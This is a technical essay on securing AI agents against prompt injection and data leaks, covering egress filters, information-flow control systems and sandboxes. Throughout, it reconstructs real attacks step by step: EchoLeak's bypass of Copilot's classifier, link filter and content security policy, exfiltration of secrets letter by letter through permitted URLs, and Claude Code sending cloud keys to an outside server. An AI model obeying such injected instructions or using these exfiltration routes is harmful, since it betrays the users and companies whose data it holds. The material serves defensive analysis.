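If sensitive text reaches the context window, an egress control may still stop it from leaving. The first task is to find every sink (a route by which data can leave), including those that are not tools. A chat window that displays images will fetch an image as soon as an answer includes its address. If the model has appended a secret to that address, the secret leaves without the user clicking anything. PromptArmor describes the same problem with link previews in Telegram and Slack. The chat application fetches the linked page to show a preview, so data can leave as soon as the agent replies. Removing the office assistant's web tool would not close this sink.

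A company or software maker can limit such requests in several ways. An allowlist restricts the system to listed domains. Web developers can apply one to images through a content security policy, which tells the user's browser where it may load material from. Microsoft used this method in May 2023 to stop Bing Chat from leaking data through images, according to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. A filter can also remove outside links and images from the model's answer before the user sees it. A company can send all of an agent's traffic through a proxy, an intermediate program that checks each destination, follows any redirects and keeps a record.

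Many reputable websites will redirect a visitor to another address. If the system checks only the first domain, an attacker can use a trusted site to send the agent to an untrusted one. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) gives this as one reason lists of trusted sites aren't enough. The other is that people visit far more sites than any list contains, and frequent warnings get them into the habit of clicking through.

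OpenAI therefore checks the whole address rather than just the domain. It runs a crawler that records public web addresses, as a search engine does, without access to anyone's conversations. ChatGPT can automatically fetch any address the crawler has already recorded. If an attacker gets the model to build a new address out of the user's data, the crawler will almost certainly not have recorded it, so ChatGPT looks for another site or warns the user. OpenAI says the warning can include the information that would be sent. OpenAI presents the method only as protection against leaks through the address itself, and it doesn't make the content of a page trustworthy.

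Like a label rule, the check has to cover every path. Embrace The Red reports that when OpenAI introduced an earlier version of the check in December 2023, its macOS and iOS apps lacked it. The post also says that developers working on new features may not know they need to add it.

An outbound filter can stop a leak only if the agent's traffic passes through it. In an attack called ShadowLeak, a hidden instruction in an email told ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to find an employee's name and address in the inbox and to open a URL controlled by the attacker. The researchers who found it reported that the leak left no network-level evidence and was almost impossible for a business customer to detect, according to The Record. The agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, so the request would not have passed through a filter on the company's own network. A company that uses a hosted agent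 has to rely on the provider's outbound controls or choose a product that lets the company set its own.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Okta cites, shows how a leak can get past several of these controls in turn. Researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found it in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything, and published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives its severity score as 9.3 out of 10. There was no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

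*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public sources. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business. Nothing happens until she asks Copilot about an internal matter. Copilot then searches her mail and files for relevant material, finds the email along with internal documents, and places both in the same context window.

Microsoft had a classifier to detect injected instructions at this point. The attacker got past it by writing the email as a request to the human recipient, without the stock phrases that such classifiers look for. The email asked for an answer that included a web address with sensitive material in it. It also asked Copilot not to mention the email, so the employee would not know where the odd answer came from.

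The attack next had to get past a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers. Copilot formats its answers in Markdown, which allows a link's address to go either beside the linked words or on a separate line further down. The filter recognised only the first form, so the attack used the second. The employee would still have had to click the link for the data to leave, so the attack had Copilot include an image instead, which her browser would load automatically.

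The last obstacle was the content security policy, which stopped the browser from loading images from unknown domains. But the policy's allowlist included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched web page previews from any address it received. The browser sent this service an address on the attacker's server with the stolen data in it, and the service passed the data on by fetching that address. The employee saw at most what looked like a broken image.

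The content security policy worked as written, since the browser contacted only an approved domain. But an allowlist controls only which computer receives the request next, not where that computer then sends it. The Teams service was a confused deputy of the kind Hardy described in 1988, because it used its place on the allowlist on behalf of someone who was not on the list.

Reddy and Gujral also judge which defences would have stopped the attack, though they neither reproduced the attack nor tested the defences. They expect that a stricter content security policy would work, as would a proxy that loads only images whose addresses carry a valid cryptographic signature. They expect neither scanning outgoing requests for personal data nor marking the outsider's email as external to stop the leak. Their judgement of scanning fits the results of *Silent Egress*, and their doubts about marking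 fit the poor record of such methods against adaptive attacks.

They also propose keeping email from unknown outside senders out of answers about internal projects, so that the injected text and the internal files never share a context window. Microsoft has since introduced a control of this type, which lets administrators stop Copilot from using external or untrusted emails in its answers (Asböck, 2026, *Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*). The control was still in preview in August 2026 and is off by default. It suits an employee who mostly asks about internal documents, but it would make the office assistant useless for answering suppliers.

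The same kind of exit appeared again in 2026 in a flaw called SearchLeak. Researchers at the security company Varonis described its three steps for the Cloud Security Alliance. The victim clicks a link to Copilot's search page, and Copilot treats text in the link as a prompt. An image in the answer then loads before Microsoft's filter has cleaned the answer. The image comes from Bing, which is on the allowlist, and Bing's image service fetches the attacker's address. The Next Web notes that a filter checking domain reputation would have passed the link because it led to microsoft.com. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it, and found no sign of malicious use.

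Allowlists can still be useful despite these two flaws. In both cases the attacker had to find a permitted service that would forward a request, which takes much more skill than registering a domain. But the owner of an allowlist has to know what each permitted service does with the requests it receives, and a domain belonging to a company as large as Microsoft may host many services.

### How much data fits through a permitted request?

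Limiting an agent to a few web requests does little good if it can write the addresses freely, because one address can hold a lot of data. Suppose an attacker can fill 2,000 characters of an address, choosing from 64 symbols (upper- and lower-case letters, digits and two punctuation marks). Each character carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits, so the address carries 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes. A 16-character password takes only 16 bytes, so one request could carry it along with a page of the employee's correspondence.

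OpenAI's check forces the attacker to choose among addresses that already exist, which greatly reduces how much data can leak. Embrace The Red describes how some can still get out. The attacker runs an ordinary website until the crawler has recorded its pages, assigns a meaning to each page, and uses an injection to tell the model those meanings. The model then visits the pages that spell out the secret, and the attacker reads the sequence in the site's logs.

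If there are M pages to choose from, each visit carries log₂ M bits, so a secret of L bits takes L / log₂ M visits, rounded up. With 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, a visit carries about 5.2 bits, and a 256-bit cryptographic key takes 50 visits. With 1,024 pages, each visit carries 10 bits and the key takes 26.

Embrace The Red suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same page twice in a session. This works well against a small website. Visiting all 36 pages in a chosen order conveys only log₂(36!), or about 138 bits, little more than half of the 256-bit key. But with 1,024 pages, the rule makes almost no difference. The number of ways to visit 26 different pages in order is 1,024 × 1,023 × … × 999, which is still larger than 2²⁵⁶, so 26 visits are still enough. If the requests also arrive in a jumbled order, only the choice of pages carries information, and the attacker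 needs 44 visits.

A limit on the number of requests protects long secrets better than short ones. Ten visits among 1,024 pages can carry 100 bits, which leaves 156 bits of the key unknown, so the key stays safe. But many business secrets are short. A single visit could reveal any salary up to about $1 million, to the nearest thousand, and one bit is enough to reveal whether the company has decided to drop a supplier.

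Ayush Paul demonstrated a leak of this type against Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Claude's web tool could open addresses that the user had typed or that its search tool had returned, but not addresses it had built from the user's data. Willison (2026), in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets*, explains that the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and a notice asking AI assistants to identify their user by following the links letter by letter. Claude revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then fixed this by stopping the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

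Anthropic's fix makes the channel much narrower, because the attacker can no longer generate new pages to suit each step. It also makes the tool less useful for ordinary research, where one page often leads to another.

These calculations concern web requests. An email to the supplier can carry as much text as the assistant writes, so an egress control on email has to depend mainly on the recipient.

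### Leaks that remain, and harm that never leaves

The following table applies each control to five possible leaks. It assumes that the labels are correct and that the software works as intended.

| Leak | Search limited to the user's rights | Label rule that hides highly confidential files | Egress control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks a support agent for another customer's record | Stops it | Stops it only by hiding such records from everyone | No effect, since the agent may reply to the customer |
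| The hidden line sends price agreements to a stranger | No effect | Stops it | Stops it if the stranger's address isn't permitted |
| The hidden line sends them to the supplier who wrote it | No effect | Stops it | No effect |
| An image address carries a payment record to an outside site | No effect | No effect, since the record is only "Internal" | Stops it unless a permitted service forwards the request |
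| The agent spells out a salary by visiting permitted pages | No effect if the user may see the salary | Stops it if the payroll file has the label | Slows it down |

The label rule does well in this table because it keeps the data out of the agent's reach, which isn't possible when the task requires the data. If the assistant has to send the supplier its own price agreement, an attacker can use the hidden line to request a rival's agreement, which has the same label and would go to the same permitted address. A more specific label could name the supplier each agreement belongs to, and a rule could compare that name with the recipient, but the label would have to carry over to any new text the model wrote after reading the agreement.

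Some attacks do not require a leak. In AppOmni's tests on ServiceNow, injected text led an agent to grant a user the administrator role. An injection could also make an agent delete records or approve a purchase. Egress controls do not stop such actions because the agent contacts only internal systems. Limiting what the agent can read helps only if the attack needs a file that the agent is blocked from reading.

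Suppose the supplier's email asks the assistant to update the bank account number in the company's payment records, and the assistant has permission to edit them. The new number comes from the email, so the assistant doesn't have to read anything confidential, and the change stays inside the company's own systems. On the next payment date, the accounting software sends the money to the attacker through the company's usual bank. Security engineers distinguish confidentiality (who may learn something) from integrity (who may change it). Sensitivity labels cover only confidentiality, so labelling every file correctly would not prevent this change.

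## Can tracking where data came from block an injected action?

The warning sign in the supplier's request to change its bank account number is that the new number came from an email written outside the company. If the system labelled the number with that origin and kept the label attached while the assistant worked, it could refuse to write the number into the payment records.

Information-flow control tracks where data came from by attaching labels to it, carrying them through every computation and checking them at each sink. Computer scientists developed the theory for ordinary programs in the 1970s. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes recent systems that apply it to agents.

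### Two labels and a check

Most of these systems use two labels, as *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, depending on who could have written it. A confidentiality label marks data as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it.

When a program combines data, the result is labelled untrusted if any input is untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the result. For example, if purchasing staff and the supplier may read one file, and purchasing staff and the outside accountant may read another, only purchasing staff may read a text that draws on both.

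*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules for checking a tool call just before it takes effect. The integrity rule allows a call with real consequences only if trusted data alone determined the choice of tool and its arguments. The confidentiality rule allows a call that sends data only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. If a system enforced only the confidentiality rule, an injection could still trigger calls, but it couldn't send data to anyone not entitled to it. Secret data could still leave under the integrity rule alone, but only if a trusted request sent it.

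Labels spread quickly in an agent. Any passage in the context window may have influenced what the model writes, so the cautious approach is to give each output the combined labels of everything in the window. Once the office assistant has read the supplier's email, everything it produces is labelled untrusted.

Suppose the supplier emails to ask what price the company currently pays it, and the email also contains the hidden line and the new bank account number. The answer is in the price agreements, which only purchasing staff may read.

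| Tool call | Integrity of the call | Permitted readers of what it sends | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the supplier's email | Trusted, since the window holds only the employee's request | Sends nothing | Allow |
| Open the price agreements | Untrusted | Sends nothing | Allow, if the company counts reading as harmless |
| Email all the agreements to a stranger | Untrusted | Purchasing staff | Refuse under both rules |
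| Email the supplier its own price | Untrusted | Purchasing staff | Refuse under both rules |
| Change the supplier's bank account number | Untrusted | Sends nothing outside | Refuse under the integrity rule |

These rules block the harmful calls that an access check would allow. They also block the reply that the employee asked for, unless two exceptions are made. The first is declassification, a decision to let data reach a new reader. The employee could release this one price to this supplier, or the company could list each supplier as a permitted reader of its own agreement. The second is endorsement, a decision to accept untrusted data as a good enough basis for a particular action. The employee could do both at once by checking the draft and sending it herself, but that would limit the assistant to writing drafts.

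### Deciding before reading

The assistant could avoid most endorsements by having a model decide on the steps while its context window contains only the employee's words. Her request already establishes that the assistant will read an email, look something up and answer the sender.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

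| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, though the agent can do little |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of calls before it reads outside data | Change the content of a planned call, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
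| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while a quarantined model without tools reads outside text | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which then runs on the outside data | Change the content that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once it has turned the prompt into a query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the answer |

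The last pattern mainly defends against users who are themselves the attackers, such as a car buyer who tries to talk a sales chatbot into a large discount.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to an email assistant much like the one in this example. They expect planning first to limit the assistant only slightly, because the choice and order of its actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. The credit note that sent the office assistant to an unexpected folder is an exception. They also warn that a hidden instruction could make a planned reply carry secrets in non-printing characters, which an employee reviewing the draft would not see. Fixing the plan protects only the choice of actions, so the content still needs labels.

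### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines the code-then-execute pattern with labels. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a program. For a question about a payment date, it might look like this:

```
email   = read_latest_email(from_contact="supplier")
invoice = ask_reader("Which invoice is this about?", email, answer="number")
record  = find_payment_record(invoice)
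reply   = ask_reader("Write a reply giving the payment date.", email, record)
send_email(to_contact="supplier", body=reply)
```

Here `ask_reader` stands for the quarantined model, which has no tools and must return the type of value the program requests. A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before every tool call, the interpreter runs a policy the developer wrote as ordinary code.

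The hidden line in the email now reaches only the quarantined model. It can't make the assistant open the price agreements, because no line of the program opens them. But it could make the quarantined model return a rival's invoice number. The program would then fetch the rival's payment record and pass it to the model that writes the reply. If the company has listed who may read each record, the tags stop the leak at the program's last line, because this supplier may not read the rival's record. A sensitivity label on the stored file would not stop the leak, because the label would not carry over to the newly written reply.

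Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, which excludes attacks whose only result is text, such as a planted document that leads to a misleading summary.

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. When a tool returns data, FIDES compares the data's label with that of the conversation so far. If adding the data would make the conversation less trusted or more secret, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, for example to forward three emails to a colleague. If the emails need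 summarising first, the model sends the variable to a quarantined model and gets the summary back as a second variable.

Each argument keeps its own label, so a policy can require a trusted recipient while accepting a message body based on untrusted text. The assistant can then answer outsiders without letting them choose who receives the answer.

Sometimes the planning model needs information from the hidden data to choose the next step. FIDES lets it query the quarantined model for a restricted type of answer, and records that type in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while free text can carry any amount. One bit is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy may accept an untrusted yes or no as the basis for an action. But the attacker can still choose the answer, which does little harm if the question is whether the email mentions an invoice, and a great deal if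 it is whether the company has approved a new bank account.

With its policy checks on, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. It completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, injections succeeded against FIDES, and hiding data lowered the share of completed tasks by 6.3%. The checks therefore provide the security, and hiding data reduces the number of tasks they block by keeping the conversation trusted for longer. AgentDojo is a fixed benchmark, with the weakness already described, but rewording an injection gains an attacker little because the checks don't depend on its wording.

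### Lowering permissions to those of the author

Willison and Bista's rule of thumb, that a model's privileges should drop to those of anyone whose text it reads, doesn't need separate labels for trust and secrecy, because it uses the permissions a company has already set. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, turn it into an exact rule. Let X be the set of principals whose information influenced an action. The action may proceed only if every principal in X has permission to take it:

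Permitted(X) = the actions that every u in X may take

Adding a principal to X can remove actions from this set but never add any. The rule derives from Biba's 1977 integrity model, in which a program loses some of its authority when it reads less trustworthy data.

In one example, a user named Ava asks an agent to create a calendar event, which she is allowed to do. If an outside document has also influenced the request, the document's author joins the set. That author isn't allowed to create events in Ava's calendar, so Conflux refuses without needing to determine whether the document contained an injection. It would also refuse the change of bank account number, because the supplier has no right to edit the payment records.

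Buckley and Schroeder de Witt suggest planning the order in which the assistant reads its sources, so that the rule interferes less with legitimate work. The employee's request names the supplier, so the assistant could fetch that supplier's records first and open the email afterwards. This doesn't help if the assistant has to read the email to learn which file it needs.

They prove that no action exceeds the permissions of anyone who influenced it, under five assumptions:

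- Every action passes through the check.
- The record of influences is complete and accurate.
- The software applies the rule as stated.
- The action that runs is the one that passed the check, under current permissions.
- The set of influencing principals is known and not empty.

The assumption about the record is the hardest to meet. If a colleague pastes the supplier's text into a memo and the system lists only the colleague as its author, the limits on the supplier no longer apply to that text. Someone who controls a mail gateway could also influence the agent without writing anything, by holding back one of two conflicting messages.

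The theorem leaves out messages, which Conflux handles under separate rules for disclosure and consent, so it doesn't cover a leak of price agreements by email. Conflux also has no measured results on attacks or task completion yet, because its AgentDojo runs were limited to read-only tasks.

Their argument about what training can achieve applies more widely. An agent could read exactly the same text in two runs, one where an authorised manager wrote it and one where an attacker did. A defence that receives only the text and the user's request must make the same decision both times, so it either allows the attacker's instruction or blocks the manager's. The harness could add the author's name to the text, but the defence would then depend on the record of authorship and on the model using it correctly. The system also needs a model that understands the employee's request, because permissions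 can't determine which of two permitted actions she wants.

### Revoking tools at the first untrusted read

A blunter way to lower an agent's privileges is to remove its dangerous tools as soon as it reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves when this prevents leaks.

The proof needs a definition of a leak that allows for intended disclosure. An assistant that answers meeting requests has to tell strangers when its owner is free, so a ban on sending anything that depends on private data would make it useless. Dongol compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an injection reveals nothing about private data that an attacker couldn't also learn by sending some email to the reference agent. Extracting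 the owner's calendar through an injection is therefore not a leak, because a genuine meeting request would reveal it too, but extracting a password reset code is, because no email would get the reference agent to send one.

Dongol defines a fence as a monitor that permanently revokes every tool an injection could call at the first untrusted read. The fence theorem states that any plan behind a fence is relatively secure, whatever the email contains and whichever instructions the model follows. When the model attempts an injected call, the monitor silently refuses it and the plan continues. The attacker receives the same messages, in the same order, that the reference agent would have sent. The proof-checking program Isabelle verified the result.

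The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call, that the times at which the model obeys injections don't depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses, and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. For an agent that runs indefinitely, it also assumes that the model eventually stops obeying injections.

The fence also has to be up before the agent reads the email. If the plan raises it one step later, an injected call can run in between and send whatever the agent already holds in memory. An agent that answers one email after another needs its tools back each time, and it can safely have them only in a fresh session, with the previous email gone from the model's context.

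For the office assistant, the fence has to cover sending email, because the hidden line is an instruction to send an email. The assistant then can't reply to the supplier. Under Dongol's definition this isn't a loss, because the reference agent works behind the same fence. A monitor that refused every call would also be relatively secure.

Much of the example falls outside the theorem. It doesn't cover hijacking without a leak, such as the change of bank account number, or agents whose model chooses every call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow. The office assistant is such an agent, so it would need a redesign before the theorem could apply. The theorem also excludes tools whose answers depend on the query, such as a search engine run by the attacker.

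Relative security can be a weak guarantee too. Suppose an agent is designed to tell anyone whether a guessed PIN is correct. For any two PINs, some guess would get different answers, so an injection that makes the agent send the PIN outright still counts as relatively secure. Dongol gives a stricter definition that excludes this case, and the fence meets it as well.

### How much protection comes from provenance?

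PACE, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested on eight benchmarks, combines two checks just before each tool call. The first builds a provenance graph of how data reached the call. If untrusted or secret data leads to an unsafe effect, it looks for the least disruptive place to cut the connection. The second turns the user's request into a limited grant of authority, with bounds on purpose, resources, arguments, budget and time, and compares the call's actual effects with that grant. Text written by the model can't widen the grant.

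Li and colleagues switched the parts on and off in 1,167 test cases with the model Qwen-3.8-27B. The difference was clearest in the AgentDojo cases.

| Checks in use | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% |
| Provenance only | 0.0% | 13.6% |
| Authority from the request only | 0.0% | 64.6% |
| Complete system | 0.0% | 67.2% |

The provenance check alone stopped every attack but also most of the useful work. The authority check also stopped every attack but blocked much less useful work, and Li and colleagues credit it with most of the security gains across the benchmarks. In the version they tested, the authority check can restore a call that the provenance check has blocked, so PACE's guarantee that no path remains from an untrusted source to an unsafe effect doesn't apply to that version. PACE's security in these tests depended more on setting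 least privilege for each request than on tracking where data came from.

On the full benchmarks, PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for the lowest in 14. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the success rate of the worst group of AgentDojo attacks fell from 100% to 8.1%, while the share of tasks completed fell only from 73.8% to 72.1%. On the harder version of another benchmark, InjecAgent, 30.8% of attacks on the same model still succeeded.

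An adaptive attack search with up to 50 runs per goal achieved 21 of 30 goals against an undefended agent and none against PACE. With only 30 goals, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11.4%. All 30 goals were outside what the user's request authorised, so the search didn't cover attacks such as the inflated refund that got past Progent.

### Leaks through ordinary requests

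Provenance can also catch leaks that involve no injection. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes an outsider who gives an agent a shared page of true and false statements about a man's health and asks it to delete the ones that don't match its records. The agent deletes the false statements, so the outsider learns that the remaining ones are true. An output filter that checks the agent's text for secrets would miss this leak, because the agent writes no text.

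This attack leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items from an agent whose prompt told it to check identity and consent before sharing anything. Asking the agent to fill in its part of a shared document leaked 52.2%. A third attack, which sent the request by email and collected the answer on a shared page, leaked 43.8%.

The FlowSeal defence labels each record with its owner, using information such as email sender fields and access lists. It tracks which records the agent has read, and a separate program intercepts every attempt to write or share. Leaks fell to 2.3%, 0.5% and 2.2% respectively. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best prompt-based defence.

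The labels only mark text for checking. A second model, isolated from the conversation, then judges whether the text reveals anything from the protected records. When Shim and colleagues removed this judge and blocked all marked text, the agent completed no harmless tasks. When they let all of it through, leaks in the shared-document attack rose to 24.9%. FlowSeal therefore still depends on a model's judgement, although the attacker can't address that model directly. It also blocks too many permissible disclosures. When the owner of the data was willing to consent, FlowSeal completed only 32.7% of the disclosures, compared with at least 61% for the prompt-based defences tested. Prompt injection was outside the study's scope.

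### Wrong labels and hidden channels

All these systems depend on correct labels at the start. They usually treat the user's own words as trusted, which is a mistake if the user has pasted in text from a website. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if the developer forgets to label it. Conflux is safer because it refuses to act when it doesn't know who wrote something, but any file without a recorded author can then block a task.

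One file can also have several authors. A payment record may include a notes field that suppliers fill in through a web form, and an injection there would look like internal data. FIDES can label each field separately, so the company could mark the notes as untrusted if someone knows that suppliers write them. Authorship is still easier to label than sensitivity because mail and document systems already record much of it.

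Correct labels can still miss information that leaks through the agent's choice of action. Suppose a program compares the supplier's price with a rival's and sends "We will order again in March" if the supplier is cheaper, or "We will be in touch" if it isn't. Neither sentence contains a price, so both pass a check that tracks only data, yet the supplier learns which price is lower. Dongol proves that an agent of this kind leaks under CaMeL-style tags. CaMeL's developers had already demonstrated two leaks, one through errors that an attacker can trigger.

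CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values with the conditions that led to them. Costa and colleagues deliberately left this channel open in FIDES, because closing it would rule out almost any visible action after the agent has read a secret. They argue that preventing direct flows is a practical compromise. It makes large thefts harder, since each choice between two messages reveals only one bit, but a short secret can still get out, as it can through permitted web addresses.

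### Lost work and slow adoption

A company using CaMeL may give up more than the reported seven percentage points. When Li and colleagues ran it with three newer models, it completed 35% to 60% of AgentDojo tasks, while undefended agents completed 63% to 76%. It completed at most 3.8% of AgentDyn's open-ended tasks. On WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, FIDES completed no tasks with one model and 60% with another.

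Li and colleagues were testing competitors to their own system, and some of their results are odd. FIDES let through more attacks on WASP than an undefended agent did, probably because of how they adapted it to the benchmark. The poor result on AgentDyn is easier to believe, because a planner can't respond to new information that it can't read.

Narisetty and colleagues give a simple example of such a task: read this email and, if it is a meeting request, add it to the calendar. The usual solution is to ask the user to endorse the action. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem in the field is which tasks of this kind can be made secure.

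Data tracking can also be hard to add to an existing agent. A company would have to rewrite its agent to use CaMeL, or adopt a new planner to use FIDES. Progent is easier to add because it checks only tool calls, but a monitor that does this can't trace how the model turned untrusted text into an argument. PACE also checks tool calls, and tries to match their arguments with data it received earlier, including common re-encodings. It can miss data that the model has paraphrased, translated or split up.

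Much of this work is still at the research stage. Shim and colleagues left FIDES out of their comparison because it was available as a notebook built on Microsoft's Agent Framework and was incompatible with their benchmarks. FlowSeal, however, has run on live Gmail and Notion accounts through a thin adapter, without changes to either service. In that small test, the page-cleaning attack leaked 34.7% of sensitive items under an existing defence and none under FlowSeal. Microsoft already has a much simpler use of provenance in a commercial product. A preview setting keeps outside email out of Copilot's answers using only one label and one rule.

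## What does a sandbox add?

A sandbox limits what a program can reach on a computer, whatever text led an agent to run that program. This limit doesn't depend on knowing who wrote each piece of text, as information-flow control does, or on recognising an attack, as a classifier does.

Sandboxes matter most for coding agents, which write and run commands, often on a developer's own machine. Suppose a developer at the office assistant's company asks a coding agent to fix a fault in the ordering website. The agent reads and edits the project's files, installs a package that strangers wrote, and runs the tests. The package's documentation contains a hidden instruction for AI agents to copy the developer's cloud keys to an outside server. Without a sandbox, the agent's commands run with all the rights of the developer's account, so the operating system lets them open the keys.

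A sandbox can restrict which files a command may read or change, which other running programs (processes) it can affect, which computers it can contact, and which credentials it can access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why a sandbox needs limits on both files and the network. An agent with open network access can send out any credentials it can read, and an agent that can change any file may be able to alter the system to regain network access.

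### What the confined code shares with the host

The main forms of isolation differ in how much of the host computer the confined code still uses. The most important shared part is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open a file or send data.

An operating-system sandbox runs the agent's commands directly on the host, and the kernel blocks any request that breaks the sandbox's rules. A container gives the commands their own view of files, processes and the network, but shares the host's kernel. A program called gVisor can run between the container and the host's kernel and handle most of the container's requests itself. A virtual machine has its own kernel and runs under a hypervisor, software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones.

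| Form | What it shares with the host | What a fault could expose | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | The kernel, and the host's real files under rules | The whole host after a kernel flaw, or real files after a careless rule | Very low |
| Container | The kernel, and any folder the operator connects | The whole host after a kernel flaw | Low |
| Container with gVisor | Limited use of the kernel, and connected folders | The host, if an attacker gets through gVisor and then the kernel | Almost none for pure calculation, but 10 to 200 times slower for some heavy file use |
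| Virtual machine | The hypervisor and hardware, and connected folders | The host, if an attacker gets through the hypervisor or its simulated devices | High |

Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if the operator sets them up correctly. The overhead of a virtual machine varies. Firecracker, a stripped-down virtual machine for servers, can start in under an eighth of a second. But *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports that the makers of the coding tool Cursor rejected virtual machines for agents on Macs because they start too slowly and use too much memory. They also rejected containers, because those would run only Linux programs, and chose Seatbelt, a sandbox built into macOS and introduced in 2007.

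The user's skill can matter as much as speed. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine because its users can't be expected to judge a shell command. The virtual machine contains only the folders the user connects to it. A deceived agent can still damage those folders, and a stronger hypervisor wouldn't prevent that.

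Isolation can also interfere with a company's other defences. Security software on the host can't monitor what happens inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but concedes that this is no substitute for live monitoring.

### Keeping keys outside

Any code that runs in a sandbox can read a key stored there. Keeping the key in a secure store doesn't help if the system then copies it into the agent's environment, as OpenAI's *Sandbox security* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend leaving such keys outside, with a proxy that adds them to approved requests. When the coding agent needs to upload its changes to GitHub, Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code works like this:

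1. The agent sends the changes to the proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose.
2. The proxy checks the credential and the request, including whether the changes are going to the permitted branch of the project.
3. The proxy attaches the real GitHub token and forwards the request.

An attacker who takes over the agent has no token to steal but can still make any request that the proxy approves during the session, so deciding which requests to approve needs as much care as storing the token.

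A proxy can't add a key to an encrypted request without decrypting it first, which requires the company to install a special certificate in the sandbox. Alternatively, the company can give the agent a tool that makes the authenticated request from outside the sandbox.

A proxy may also have to reject keys that an attacker supplies. Anthropic describes a flaw in Cowork that a third party reported. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's own key for Anthropic's service. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only the token issued for that session. This identity check stops the leak because the upload used the attacker's key.

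### One attack, two agents

The office assistant's injected calls all go out under the employee's identity. They also take effect on other computers, so a sandbox is much less useful for the assistant than for the coding agent.

| Injected action | Where it takes effect | What the sandbox does |
|---|---|---|
| The coding agent reads the developer's cloud keys | Developer's computer | Blocks it if the rules hide that folder |
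| The coding agent sends the keys to an unknown server | Network | Blocks it |
| The coding agent changes the developer's system settings | Developer's computer | Blocks it |
| The coding agent adds a security hole to the website's code | Project folder | Nothing, since the task requires writing there |
| The assistant opens the price agreements | Company's file service | Nothing |
| The assistant emails them to a stranger | Mail provider's servers | Nothing |
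| The assistant changes the supplier's bank account number | Company's accounting system | Nothing |

Even in a perfect virtual machine, the assistant would need a connection to the mail service, which would accept a valid token and send the stolen agreements. A proxy that held this token would attach it to the harmful email as well as the legitimate reply, unless it also had rules about recipients or content. With some connectors, the request starts outside the sandbox. For example, when a developer connects an agent to a remote tool through OpenAI's service, the connection comes from OpenAI's servers.

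A sandbox would still prevent an attacker from stealing the mail token for later use. If the assistant ran code to analyse a supplier's spreadsheet, the sandbox would also keep that code from reaching the rest of the employee's computer. It would not stop the hidden line in the supplier's email from influencing the assistant.

A sandbox can stop attacks on the coding agent that training does not. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary set-up steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud keys and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instructions came from the user, the model's defences against injected text had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file access and outgoing traffic stop such an attack.

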